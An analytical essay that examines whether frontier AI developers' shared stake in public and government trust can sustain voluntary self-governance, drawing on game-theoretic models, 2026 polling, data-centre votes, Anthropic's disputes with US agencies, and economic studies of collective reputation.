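# Do AI developers' shared interests in public and government trust sustain self-governance?

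## The argument from trust to self-governance

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of general capability. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The group is small because training such a model takes a lot of money, computing hardware, data and specialist staff, and a company that gets ahead can secure these before its rivals do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, lists this among the usual advantages of moving first. Some capable models come from outside the group. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, pointed out in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) that businesses also use open-weight models,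 mostly Chinese ones, which anyone can download and modify.

Frontier developers may all lose large sums if the public or governments stop trusting the industry. Some people conclude that this shared interest will make the companies adopt safety measures and keep to them without a law requiring it. The idea has official backing in the United States. President Trump said AI firms should police themselves when six companies signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

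### Trust, trustworthiness and self-governance

Self-governance means that companies set, monitor and enforce rules for their own conduct, individually or together, without being legally required to. They therefore need reasons other than law to follow the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models already in use, lists reputation, contracts and pressure between companies as such reasons, and notes that a self-governance scheme binds only those who sign it.

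AI developers usually govern themselves through voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law requires them to make. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), for example, several companies promised to test their systems for safety before release and to let outsiders test them too.

Two kinds of trust matter to a developer. Public trust is people's willingness to rely on developers and to tolerate what they build. Government trust is officials' willingness to buy from developers, leave them unregulated or let them release a model. A company can have one without the other, and officials can withdraw their trust quickly. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Washington restricted or delayed models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI within five weeks in the summer of 2026, because it feared what the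 models could do in cyberattacks.

Trustworthiness is whether a developer is in fact safe and honest, which is separate from whether people trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Volkswagen shows that a company can be trusted without being trustworthy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company installed software in certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Volkswagen was telling buyers that its "Clean Diesel" cars met stringent emission requirements. The affected models went back to the 2009 model year, but the EPA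 did not issue a notice of violation until September 2015. Until then, the cars passed their emissions tests and customers kept buying them.

The mismatch can also run the other way. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observes that people are often suspicious of the trustworthy and credulous towards the untrustworthy, so polls of attitudes are not useful evidence of who deserves trust. A poll showing rising confidence in an AI company would measure public trust but not the company's safety.

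### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Losing public or government trust would cost a developer dearly.
2. One developer's failure lowers trust in all of them.
3. Developers will therefore restrain themselves and one another.
4. They will do so even when restraint is expensive.
5. Real safety is what keeps trust.

Conclusion: self-governance holds without law.

The idea that losing trust costs a company money is close to textbook economics. Askell and colleagues explain that buyers who learn a product is unsafe pay less for it or go elsewhere, that the maker's reputation suffers, and that lawsuits or burdensome regulation may follow. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to consider these consequences in advance. The argument holds even if companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues assume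 for the sake of analysis. They find that assumption implausible and regard it as a worst case, since concern for other people mostly pushes companies towards safety as well. However, the mechanism works only if buyers find out about the danger, and it gives a company less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the fullest statement of the claim that one AI developer's disgrace hurts the others. He borrows a phrase from American nuclear power, whose plant owners realised after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other". He expects AI developers to be in the same position, with one careless developer able to devastate the whole industry. Trout proposes insurance as the remedy and works for a company that insures AI products, so he has a stake in the diagnosis. He also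 concedes that no such AI accident had happened when he wrote, so his case rests on analogy with other industries.

It is a longer step from a common stake to actual restraint. Askell and colleagues model two companies, each of which either develops responsibly ("cooperates") or cuts corners ("defects"). Let *a* be a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it alone cooperates, *c* when it alone defects and *d* when both defect, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other's cooperating. Cooperation is then rational if

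*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Anything that raises *p*, *a* or *b*, or lowers *c* or *d*, helps. A crude way to add a shared loss of trust to the formula is to assume that cutting corners always gains a company *g*, and that both companies lose *L* as soon as either one cuts corners. If the rival is careful, a company that cuts corners gains *g* − *L* overall, which is a loss whenever *L* is larger than *g*. If the rival is already cutting corners, the trust is already lost, so cutting corners still gains *g*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* × *L* > *g*, where *p* is the probability that the rival is careful. When the loss is four times the gain, a company has to think it more than 25% likely that its rival will hold back.

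So a shared interest in trust gives each developer a reason for restraint, but that reason is only as strong as the developer's confidence that the others will show restraint too. Cooperation is easier in a real industry than in this model in one respect, because the companies deal with each other repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that this lets each side build a track record and punish a breach.

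Developers have to talk to one another to restrain one another, and antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, makes that harder. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that developers who work together on safety could avoid a race to the bottom, and reports that people inside the companies worry about antitrust law. Anthropic has asked regulators to say what safety coordination the law permits. Companies may need some help from government before they can act on their shared interest in trust.

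Responsible development takes staff and testing time, and it can reduce sales. Askell and colleagues give the example of declining to build a profitable facial recognition system because it would undermine civil liberties. The larger drawback is delay. In a race, a company that cuts its safety work gets ahead of the others, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. In the formula, *g* grows with the benefit of being first, and the premise amounts to claiming that *g* never exceeds *p* × *L*. Askell and colleagues note that this benefit may be modest, since late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers. They also consider the possibility that a single breakthrough puts one company years ahead of everyone else, in which case they think market pressure and liability might do little to encourage safety.

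The premise about real safety has a precedent in Russell Hardin's theory of trust, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Hardin held that people are trustworthy when their interest in maintaining a relationship leads them to take the other party's interests as their own. The argument about AI developers is nearly the same. The objection is that such people need to look after only the interests whose neglect the other party would notice. The encyclopedia gives the example of an employer who treats his female staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He reliably serves their visible interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

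The argument therefore depends largely on how much the public can notice about an AI company. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) says that people outside a developer are often poorly placed to judge whether its actions match its stated principles. It draws a comparison with flying, where passengers' trust in an aircraft maker comes from the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround it and has little to do with its advertising about safety. If this is right, aviation earned its trust partly through law.

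### A strong conclusion and a weaker one

The argument needs all five premises to conclude that self-governance holds without law. Fewer premises are enough for the more modest conclusion that developers' shared interest in trust pushes them towards safety, but not hard enough without outside support.

If developers will pay for testing but will not hold back a profitable model, their shared interest in trust still leads them to test, but law has to secure the delay. If trust depends on how safe a company appears, an external auditor (an outside body that checks whether a developer does what it says) can bring appearance closer to fact, so that a company has to be safer to gain trust. If companies will not discipline a careless rival, a regulator can. Trout reports this arrangement in US nuclear power, where the industry polices itself but the federal regulator can still revoke a licence.

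Even the modest conclusion requires the first two premises to be at least partly true. If losing trust did developers little harm, they would have no motive that outsiders could support. If one company's scandal didn't affect the others, each would still protect its own reputation, but the shared interest would be gone, and a company might even benefit from a rival's scandal. The other three premises determine how much outside support is necessary.

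Most of the writers named so far hold some version of the modest view. Nguyen, at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomes the companies' promises and wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation with power to certify developers and enforce standards on them. Brundage and colleagues say that being able to check developers' claims would not be enough without oversight bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

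Even a sympathetic account of self-governance relies on law for enforcement. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the flexibility of voluntary rules. It also approves of companies making their promises in public, because the FTC could then punish those who break them. It raises the problem of a new developer that never signed, but offers only the hope that courts might come to treat the promises as an industry standard.

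### Why the argument deserves a hearing

The best reasons for relying on companies concern the limits of government more than the companies' motives. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on published literature, interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis. They concluded that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. Private firms do most of the frontier research, the technology moves faster than policy, and much of its impact is in areas that states don't directly control.

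Companies, by contrast, are closest to where the risks originate. The RAND paper recommends that frontier developers maintain a distinct team for AI risk, give staff a formal route for escalating concerns and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It also suggests that large purchasers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business, and that employers, unions and community organisations could help people through the disruption and give them credible information about risks and benefits. Much of the appeal of these measures is that they are feasible under existing law.

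Askell and colleagues had already raised two practical difficulties with regulation. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail to write good rules, and AI companies can generally move abroad to escape national rules. Bad rules can also discourage innovation or even increase the danger.

These are good reasons to want companies to act, but weaker reasons to expect that they will. A company close to a risk has knowledge of it and the means to reduce it. The five premises are supposed to settle whether the company will use them when a rival is a month behind. Cibralic and colleagues do not claim to settle that question. They present action by companies and civil society as a way to compensate for gaps in what government does and to reinforce public policy. ISDUS's *Beyond Regulation*, a reply to their report, agrees that waiting for federal legislation is bound to fail but objects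 that RAND relies too heavily on voluntary corporate governance.

The slowness of government can also be a reason to start building public oversight early. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that because governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI, they have to start before the technology arrives. On that view, self-governance is at most a stopgap until governments have that capacity.

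The developers' own behaviour raises doubts about the strong conclusion. By July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the people with the most money, computing power and reason to fear losses were lobbying hardest for regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was calling for a US-led international forum to certify companies and safety standards. If the executives mean what they say, they doubt that their shared interest is enough. But critics suspect regulatory capture, in which established firms help to write rules that they can afford and start-ups cannot, and if that is the motive, the lobbying is little evidence of whether self-governance would work.

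## What public and government trust is worth to a developer

Distrust can cost a developer money in at least six ways. Customers can leave, communities can refuse data centres, governments can stop buying from the company or block its models, investors can pay less for its shares, and staff can quit. In 2026 distrust seems to have had little effect on developers' sales but to have caused them a good deal of political trouble. But a loss gives a company a reason to be safer only if being safer would have prevented it, and much of the political trouble was about electricity bills, water and quarrels with the administration.

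### Customers

Americans used AI more in March 2026 than a year earlier, but thought worse of it. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults on 19–23 March, and 51% said they used AI to research topics, up from 37%, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). The share who had never used AI fell to 27%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Only 21% said they trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time.

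Most polls ask about AI as a technology rather than about the companies, but Quinnipiac asked about trust in the companies' leaders in a national poll of adults released on 30 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% had no trust at all in them, 29% had not so much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Reuters and Ipsos got a similar result. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. That poll surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days to 20 September, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives its margin of error as 3 points.

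Many people also wanted the companies to slow down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried an Associated Press-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

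Trend figures suggest that most of the alarm in these polls predates the summer's security incidents at AI companies and the public warnings from their executives, though some of it could be a passing reaction to that news. In September, 53% of people told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good, little changed from March. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 62% thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes that as roughly the same share as in August 2025. The share of adults telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36% to 39% between August and September.

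An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos helps explain why people keep using a technology they dislike. Ipsos drew the respondents from its KnowledgePanel, a standing panel of Americans. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but they split 50% to 49% on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can keep paying for it and still vote for a candidate who promises to restrict the company that makes it.

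Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, because on 26 October it filed an S-1, the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, against $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025. Growth slowed to about 45% over those three months, which he attributes to a strong rival model from OpenAI, disappointment with several of Anthropic's own models, problems with data retention on its Fable model and perhaps a seasonal lull. Of these, only data retention has much to do with trust, and it concerns the handling of customers' data rather than whether the model might be dangerous.

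Rising sales make it hard to argue that general unease about AI drives customers away, though sales might have risen faster without it. Askell and colleagues' point about who gets hurt applies here. A buyer has a direct reason to leave if a product leaks her data or ruins her work, but the harms that worry people in these polls, such as lost jobs and hacked computer systems, fall largely on people other than the buyer.

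### Permission to build data centres

Developers need data centres to train and run their models, and a data centre needs land, water, electricity and usually permission. Opponents can withhold that permission while still using AI. About two-thirds of respondents to the ABC poll opposed building new data centres in the United States. In an NBC News exit poll at the midterm elections on 3 November, 76% of voters said they would oppose one in their own community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

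Where residents could vote directly on data centres, they mostly voted to restrict them. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, count 47 local measures to restrict data centres, of which 44 passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) counts 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio. In Trenton, a small city north of Cincinnati, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. The electorates were small, though, with about 266,000 votes in total by Slade and colleagues' count, 77% of them for restriction. The voters may also have been unusually motivated, because many had a project planned nearby.

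State governments can do far more damage to a developer's plans than towns can. Texas had courted the industry, and its governor, Greg Abbott, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". But Slade and colleagues report that in 2026 he paused all new data-centre connections to the grid during an energy audit. Nazzaro and Frazin describe a halt to new permits, but say the state kept issuing some until the advocacy group Public Citizen noticed and the state shut down its automatic system. Abbott then lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium on data-centre construction.

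The best available estimate of how opposition could affect data-centre construction comes from Goldman Sachs, which told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. That capacity would not necessarily be lost, since a moratorium may only delay a project or move it to another state. Grid capacity would limit construction even in a state that strongly supported AI companies. Rob Gramlich, who runs a consulting firm that studies power markets, told Broadband Breakfast that large users had asked for about 200 gigawatts in Texas, more than double the grid's record peak of about 85.5 gigawatts.

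What people object to about data centres matters for the argument about self-governance. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes voters worried about electricity prices and Texas ranchers worried about their water. In a Gallup poll that Slade and colleagues cite, 72% of respondents gave environmental or quality-of-life concerns. Other explanations come closer to trust in the companies. Alex Roark, a former Federal Communications Commission official, told Broadband Breakfast that voters resent the concentration of power in a few hands, and that many data centres arrived under non-disclosure agreements with no community input. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, sees data centres as a symbol of people's fear that AI will replace them.

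None of these complaints is mainly about whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. A developer that wanted to win over a hostile town would pay for its own power lines, publish its water use and hold public meetings. OpenAI did something similar two days after the election, when it published new commitments to the communities where it builds. International Business Times, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI was also planning a public relations campaign that included renaming data centres "AI compute campuses". Distrust can clearly make it harder to build data centres, but so far it has given developers more reason to address local complaints than to be careful with their models.

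### The November 2026 midterms

AI, mostly in the form of data centres, probably helped some candidates and hurt others in November, but it is hard to show that it decided any major race. In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for the House of Representatives, and another 33% called them a major one. AI ranked last of the five issues listed, well behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%. Democrats won control of Congress on a national swing that had several causes, and their candidates often presented data centres as part of the cost of living.

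Politicians' behaviour may be better evidence than what voters told pollsters. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Candidates also changed their positions. David Crowley, who became governor-elect of Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent. According to the tracking project Data Center Watch, 32 of the 34 winners in governors' races that the Associated Press had called supported tighter rules on data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoria.

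A Republican primary in Utah in June is a cleaner test, because a national swing towards the Democrats can't decide it. Stuart Adams, the state Senate's longest-serving president, had championed a proposed AI campus of up to 9 gigawatts near the Great Salt Lake. He lost by 43% to 34%. Two county commissioners who backed the project also lost. This is one local case, but it shows that supporting the industry can end a safe political career.

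The industry's money didn't buy much protection. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans. A political committee close to the industry spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina and lost, though some candidates whom industry groups had backed in the primaries won in November. The developers weren't all on one side, since Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a group that wants stricter regulation.

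The new Congress can burden developers without passing a law, for example by issuing subpoenas, and Miller and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey promising many of them.

### Government contracts

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a developer can lose officials' trust by insisting on limits to how its models are used. Anthropic wanted safeguards to stop the military from using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for whatever its contract allowed. In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security. By March the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department remove a supplier's products and forbid contractors to use them in defence work.

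Two federal courts have since ruled on the designation, under different rules. On 27 August a court in California held that it was unlawful retaliation, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records. The judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the two judges in the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In their view, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block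 work that the department considered authorised and necessary.

The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, so both rulings can stand. Officials may have wanted to punish a critic and also had a lawful reason to drop a supplier they couldn't fully control. Claude's safety for the public was not the problem in either case. If anything, the Pentagon found Claude too restricted. A developer that wanted the Pentagon's trust above all would have removed the restrictions.

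The exclusion seems to have cost Anthropic less than the political uproar would suggest. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models (Fortune, 2026), and Hegseth boasted of having thrown Anthropic out for good. The appeals ruling doesn't bar the company from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic's total revenue kept climbing after the designation, so the lost defence work can't have been a large part of the business. A developer that depended on military customers would lose more. The bar on contractors could also add to Anthropic's losses if large firms stop using Claude altogether because keeping it out of only their defence work is too much trouble.

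### Permission to release and export models

Blocking a model outright is a stronger measure than declining to buy it. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* explains that the order applied both inside the United States and abroad, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns.

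The revenue figures above put a rough ceiling of $2.4 billion on the lost sales. If third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than second-quarter revenue, Anthropic earned about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day, which comes to $2.4 billion over nineteen days. The real loss must have been far smaller, because the order covered only two models that had barely gone on sale. The discovery that the government could switch off a flagship product at short notice probably did Anthropic more harm than the lost sales. Anthropic said the order came without specific details of the government's concerns.

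It is unclear whether safety concerns drove the order. Anthropic said the government seemed to believe that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company replied that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If that is right, the order singled out Anthropic for a widely available capability, three months after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. The Cato Institute, which calls the controls a de facto market ban, warns that such wide executive discretion is open to abuse and cites the Pentagon dispute as proof.

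There is also evidence that the security concern was genuine. After talks with the government, OpenAI held back the broad release of GPT-5.6 and offered it only to vetted partners, although its president was a large donor to Republican campaigns. Commerce's terms for letting Anthropic's models return were also mostly about security. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

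A developer that tries to keep the government's trust will only sometimes make its models safer, because officials reward compliance whether or not what they ask for makes anyone safer. Looking for security flaws and reporting attacks protects the public whatever officials' motives are. Giving way on surveillance or autonomous weapons would have pleased the Pentagon but removed a protection. Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but objected to the government choosing his customers.

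Speaking up about safety can damage a developer's relations with officials. Anthropic told prospective investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays a Politico report. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to say less about the dangers of its products.

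### Staff

Employees see far more of a developer's conduct than customers or voters do, so their trust should follow that conduct more closely. Some leave when they lose that trust. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 because he believed it was not behaving responsibly, and an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September 2026 over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The Anthropic researcher was worried about where the technology is heading, which a safer employer might not have been able to change.

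A departure can be expensive because these companies have few employees relative to their revenue. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year. That average doesn't measure what a company loses when one researcher leaves, but key people are hard to replace, and Anthropic lists losing them as a risk. Two well-publicised resignations aren't evidence that distrust has made it harder to recruit. Anthropic's revenue and the value of its shares have made its jobs very attractive.

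### Investors

Investors could in theory value a distrusted company's shares lower to reflect all these losses, but so far they don't seem to have done this much to Anthropic. Its valuation stood at $965 billion when the export order came, after the Pentagon's blacklisting, and by late October observers expected it to top $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. When the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how the suspension of Fable would affect the share sale, it cut the chance of a sale before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, but its median forecast of the company's market value after listing rose to $1.09 trillion. FutureSearch reasoned that the order mattered because Anthropic would have to disclose it and answer regulators' questions, and much less because customers would leave.

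The midterms did more visible damage, though mostly to companies other than AI developers. The day after the vote, shares of CoreWeave and Iren, which supply computing capacity for AI, fell about 9% and 11%. Nvidia, which makes the chips, fell 1.5%. A basket of AI shares that Goldman Sachs tracks had already dropped 15% in October, so investors were also nervous for other reasons.

Anthropic's finances could make a future loss of trust more damaging. It has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of those deals, while its customers largely pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower-than-expected growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which would carry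 it through a bad year or two. Shareholders who thought management had wasted the public's trust would have little power to replace those managers, because the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

Anthropic's S-1 is the clearest statement by any developer of what it thinks it could lose. Of its 335 pages, 93 are about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's equivalent, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that a failure to manage AI safety could hurt its brand, business and results. OpenAI said in June that it had submitted its own S-1 confidentially, so its list of risks will stay private until it files publicly. Such lists are weak evidence of how likely a loss is, because companies going public routinely disclose a wide range of risks, as the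 finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and leaving one out can expose them to lawsuits.

One of Anthropic's warnings to investors is less routine, because it concerns mistakes the company can't prevent. Even if its own models cause no harm, Anthropic said, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

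## Shared reputation and the free-rider problem

In its warning, Anthropic assumes that people would blame every developer for an accident at one of them. Economists call this kind of harm a spillover, and since at least the early 1980s they have looked for it, and often found it, in industries from nuclear power to painkillers. But firms that share a reputation won't necessarily protect it. A firm that pays to protect the industry's reputation shares the benefit with rivals who may have paid nothing, so each has a reason to free-ride by leaving the work to the others.

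### How firms come to share a reputation

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) treats a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' reputations. Someone deciding whether to trust a member knows only part of his record, so she judges him partly by how the group has behaved. An earlier version (Tirole, 1993) applies the idea to corruption. In the model, some people never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating today against the loss of their reputation. A buyer can give someone either a valuable job that goes badly wrong if he cheats or a less valuable job with less at stake. She has only some chance of finding out if he has cheated before.

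The model can settle into either of two states. If most people are honest, buyers tend to trust strangers, so opportunists have a reputation worth protecting. If most people cheat, buyers suspect everyone, so honesty earns little and opportunists cheat, which confirms the suspicion. Tirole then asks what happens if cheating becomes more profitable for a single period. In his example, the damage is permanent as long as turnover is slow. People who cheated have already spoiled their records, so they have less to lose by continuing. Newcomers have clean records, but buyers can't tell them from longer-standing members, so they gain little from honesty and start to cheat too. A brief crackdown doesn't undo the damage, though Tirole cautions that he has no general proof that corruption rises faster than it falls.

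A year or two of reckless racing between AI developers could have a similar effect, with later companies inheriting the public's suspicion. The comparison is imperfect, because Tirole was thinking of officials and factory workers whom outsiders barely know, whereas the public knows OpenAI and Google by name. But outsiders can't see how thoroughly each company tests its models or guards its systems, so they may well judge those things by what they think of AI companies in general.

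The theory applies only when outsiders have partial information about what each member does. Tirole notes that the group's reputation would be irrelevant if outsiders saw everything, and that no member would have reason to protect it if they saw nothing. This complicates the argument about self-governance, because the more the public lumps developers together, the more one developer's scandal hurts the others, but the less each developer gains by being careful.

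Car workers are in much the same position, since buyers don't know who built their cars. Tirole explains that these workers still have a reason to do good work because the manufacturer can watch them and fire the careless ones. No one has a similar power to remove a frontier developer from the AI industry.

King, Lenox and Barnett applied similar reasoning to whole industries in 2002. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains their argument that competing firms share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and nobody owns. Each fisher keeps the whole catch but bears only part of the harm from depleting the stock, so each takes too many fish. An industry's reputation becomes a commons when one firm's actions change how people judge the others. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, an executive at the rival oil company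 Amoco complained of being "painted with the same brush".

Outsiders may also punish firms as a group because they can't tell which ones deserve it, or because a single policy for all of them is easier to run. When the US government couldn't tell which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. Campaigners against poor working conditions boycotted Nike and Starbucks, although conditions at those companies' suppliers were no worse than at their rivals' and sometimes better. Barnett and King point out that such arbitrary targeting puts every firm in the industry at risk.

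AI developers face both collective and individual punishment. Voters mostly can't target a single company, but officials can. A town that bans large data centres keeps out careful and careless companies alike, but the US export order of June 2026 applied to two Anthropic models and left other developers' models on sale.

A bad reputation may not spread between firms just because they are in the same industry. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, model two groups of producers. Customers can tell the groups apart but can't observe what good work costs each one. If the two costs are unrelated, a bad experience with one group gives customers no reason to think worse of the other. If the costs are the same, shoddy work by one group suggests that good work is unprofitable for the other too, so customers think worse of both.

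On this reasoning, an AI accident caused by a training method every developer uses is evidence about all of them. If the cause is instead one company's failure to lock down a test system, the accident is evidence mostly about that company, provided that outsiders learn the cause, which they often won't, at least not quickly.

Evans and Guinnane's historical example is the small cooperative banks of nineteenth-century Germany. Leaders of the mainly urban banks said that the public saw all cooperatives as alike, so bad news about a rural one could harm theirs. They campaigned for compulsory audits, and an 1889 law required one every two years. The urban and rural groups each still complained that the other's low standards were harming them. Evans and Guinnane have reservations about the case for common rules. In their model, putting two different groups under one auditor gives them a common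 reputation only if their costs of quality are similar enough and the cost of serving each extra customer falls as output grows.

### What happened to rivals' shares

Researchers can measure spillover using share prices. They work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, use that to predict the shares' return around the time of a rival's accident, and treat any shortfall as investors' estimate of the damage to that company.

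Barnett and King summarise several studies of this kind. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that when one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1%. The effect was stronger among carmakers, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the recalling company. A 1989 study by Mitchell estimated that makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after somebody fatally tampered with Tylenol painkillers, though the manufacturer was also a victim of the tampering. Economists have since disputed how much recalls cost even the recalling company, because share prices sometimes recover within about a week.

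Three Mile Island is closer to what people fear from AI, since it was a frightening accident with a technology that few people understood. Studies disagree about which utilities lost value because of it. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, describe a dramatic effect on shares throughout the electric utility industry. Barnett and King cite work by Hill and Schneeweis that also found a loss across all electric utilities. *Investor perceptions of nuclear power* reports that companies with nuclear plants lost value relative to companies without them, first when the accident happened and again in the summer of 1980, when it became clear that cleaning up such an accident could cost over $1 billion and that insurance wouldn't cover all of it. If so, investors distinguished between firms by the type of plant they owned rather than by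 how well they ran it.

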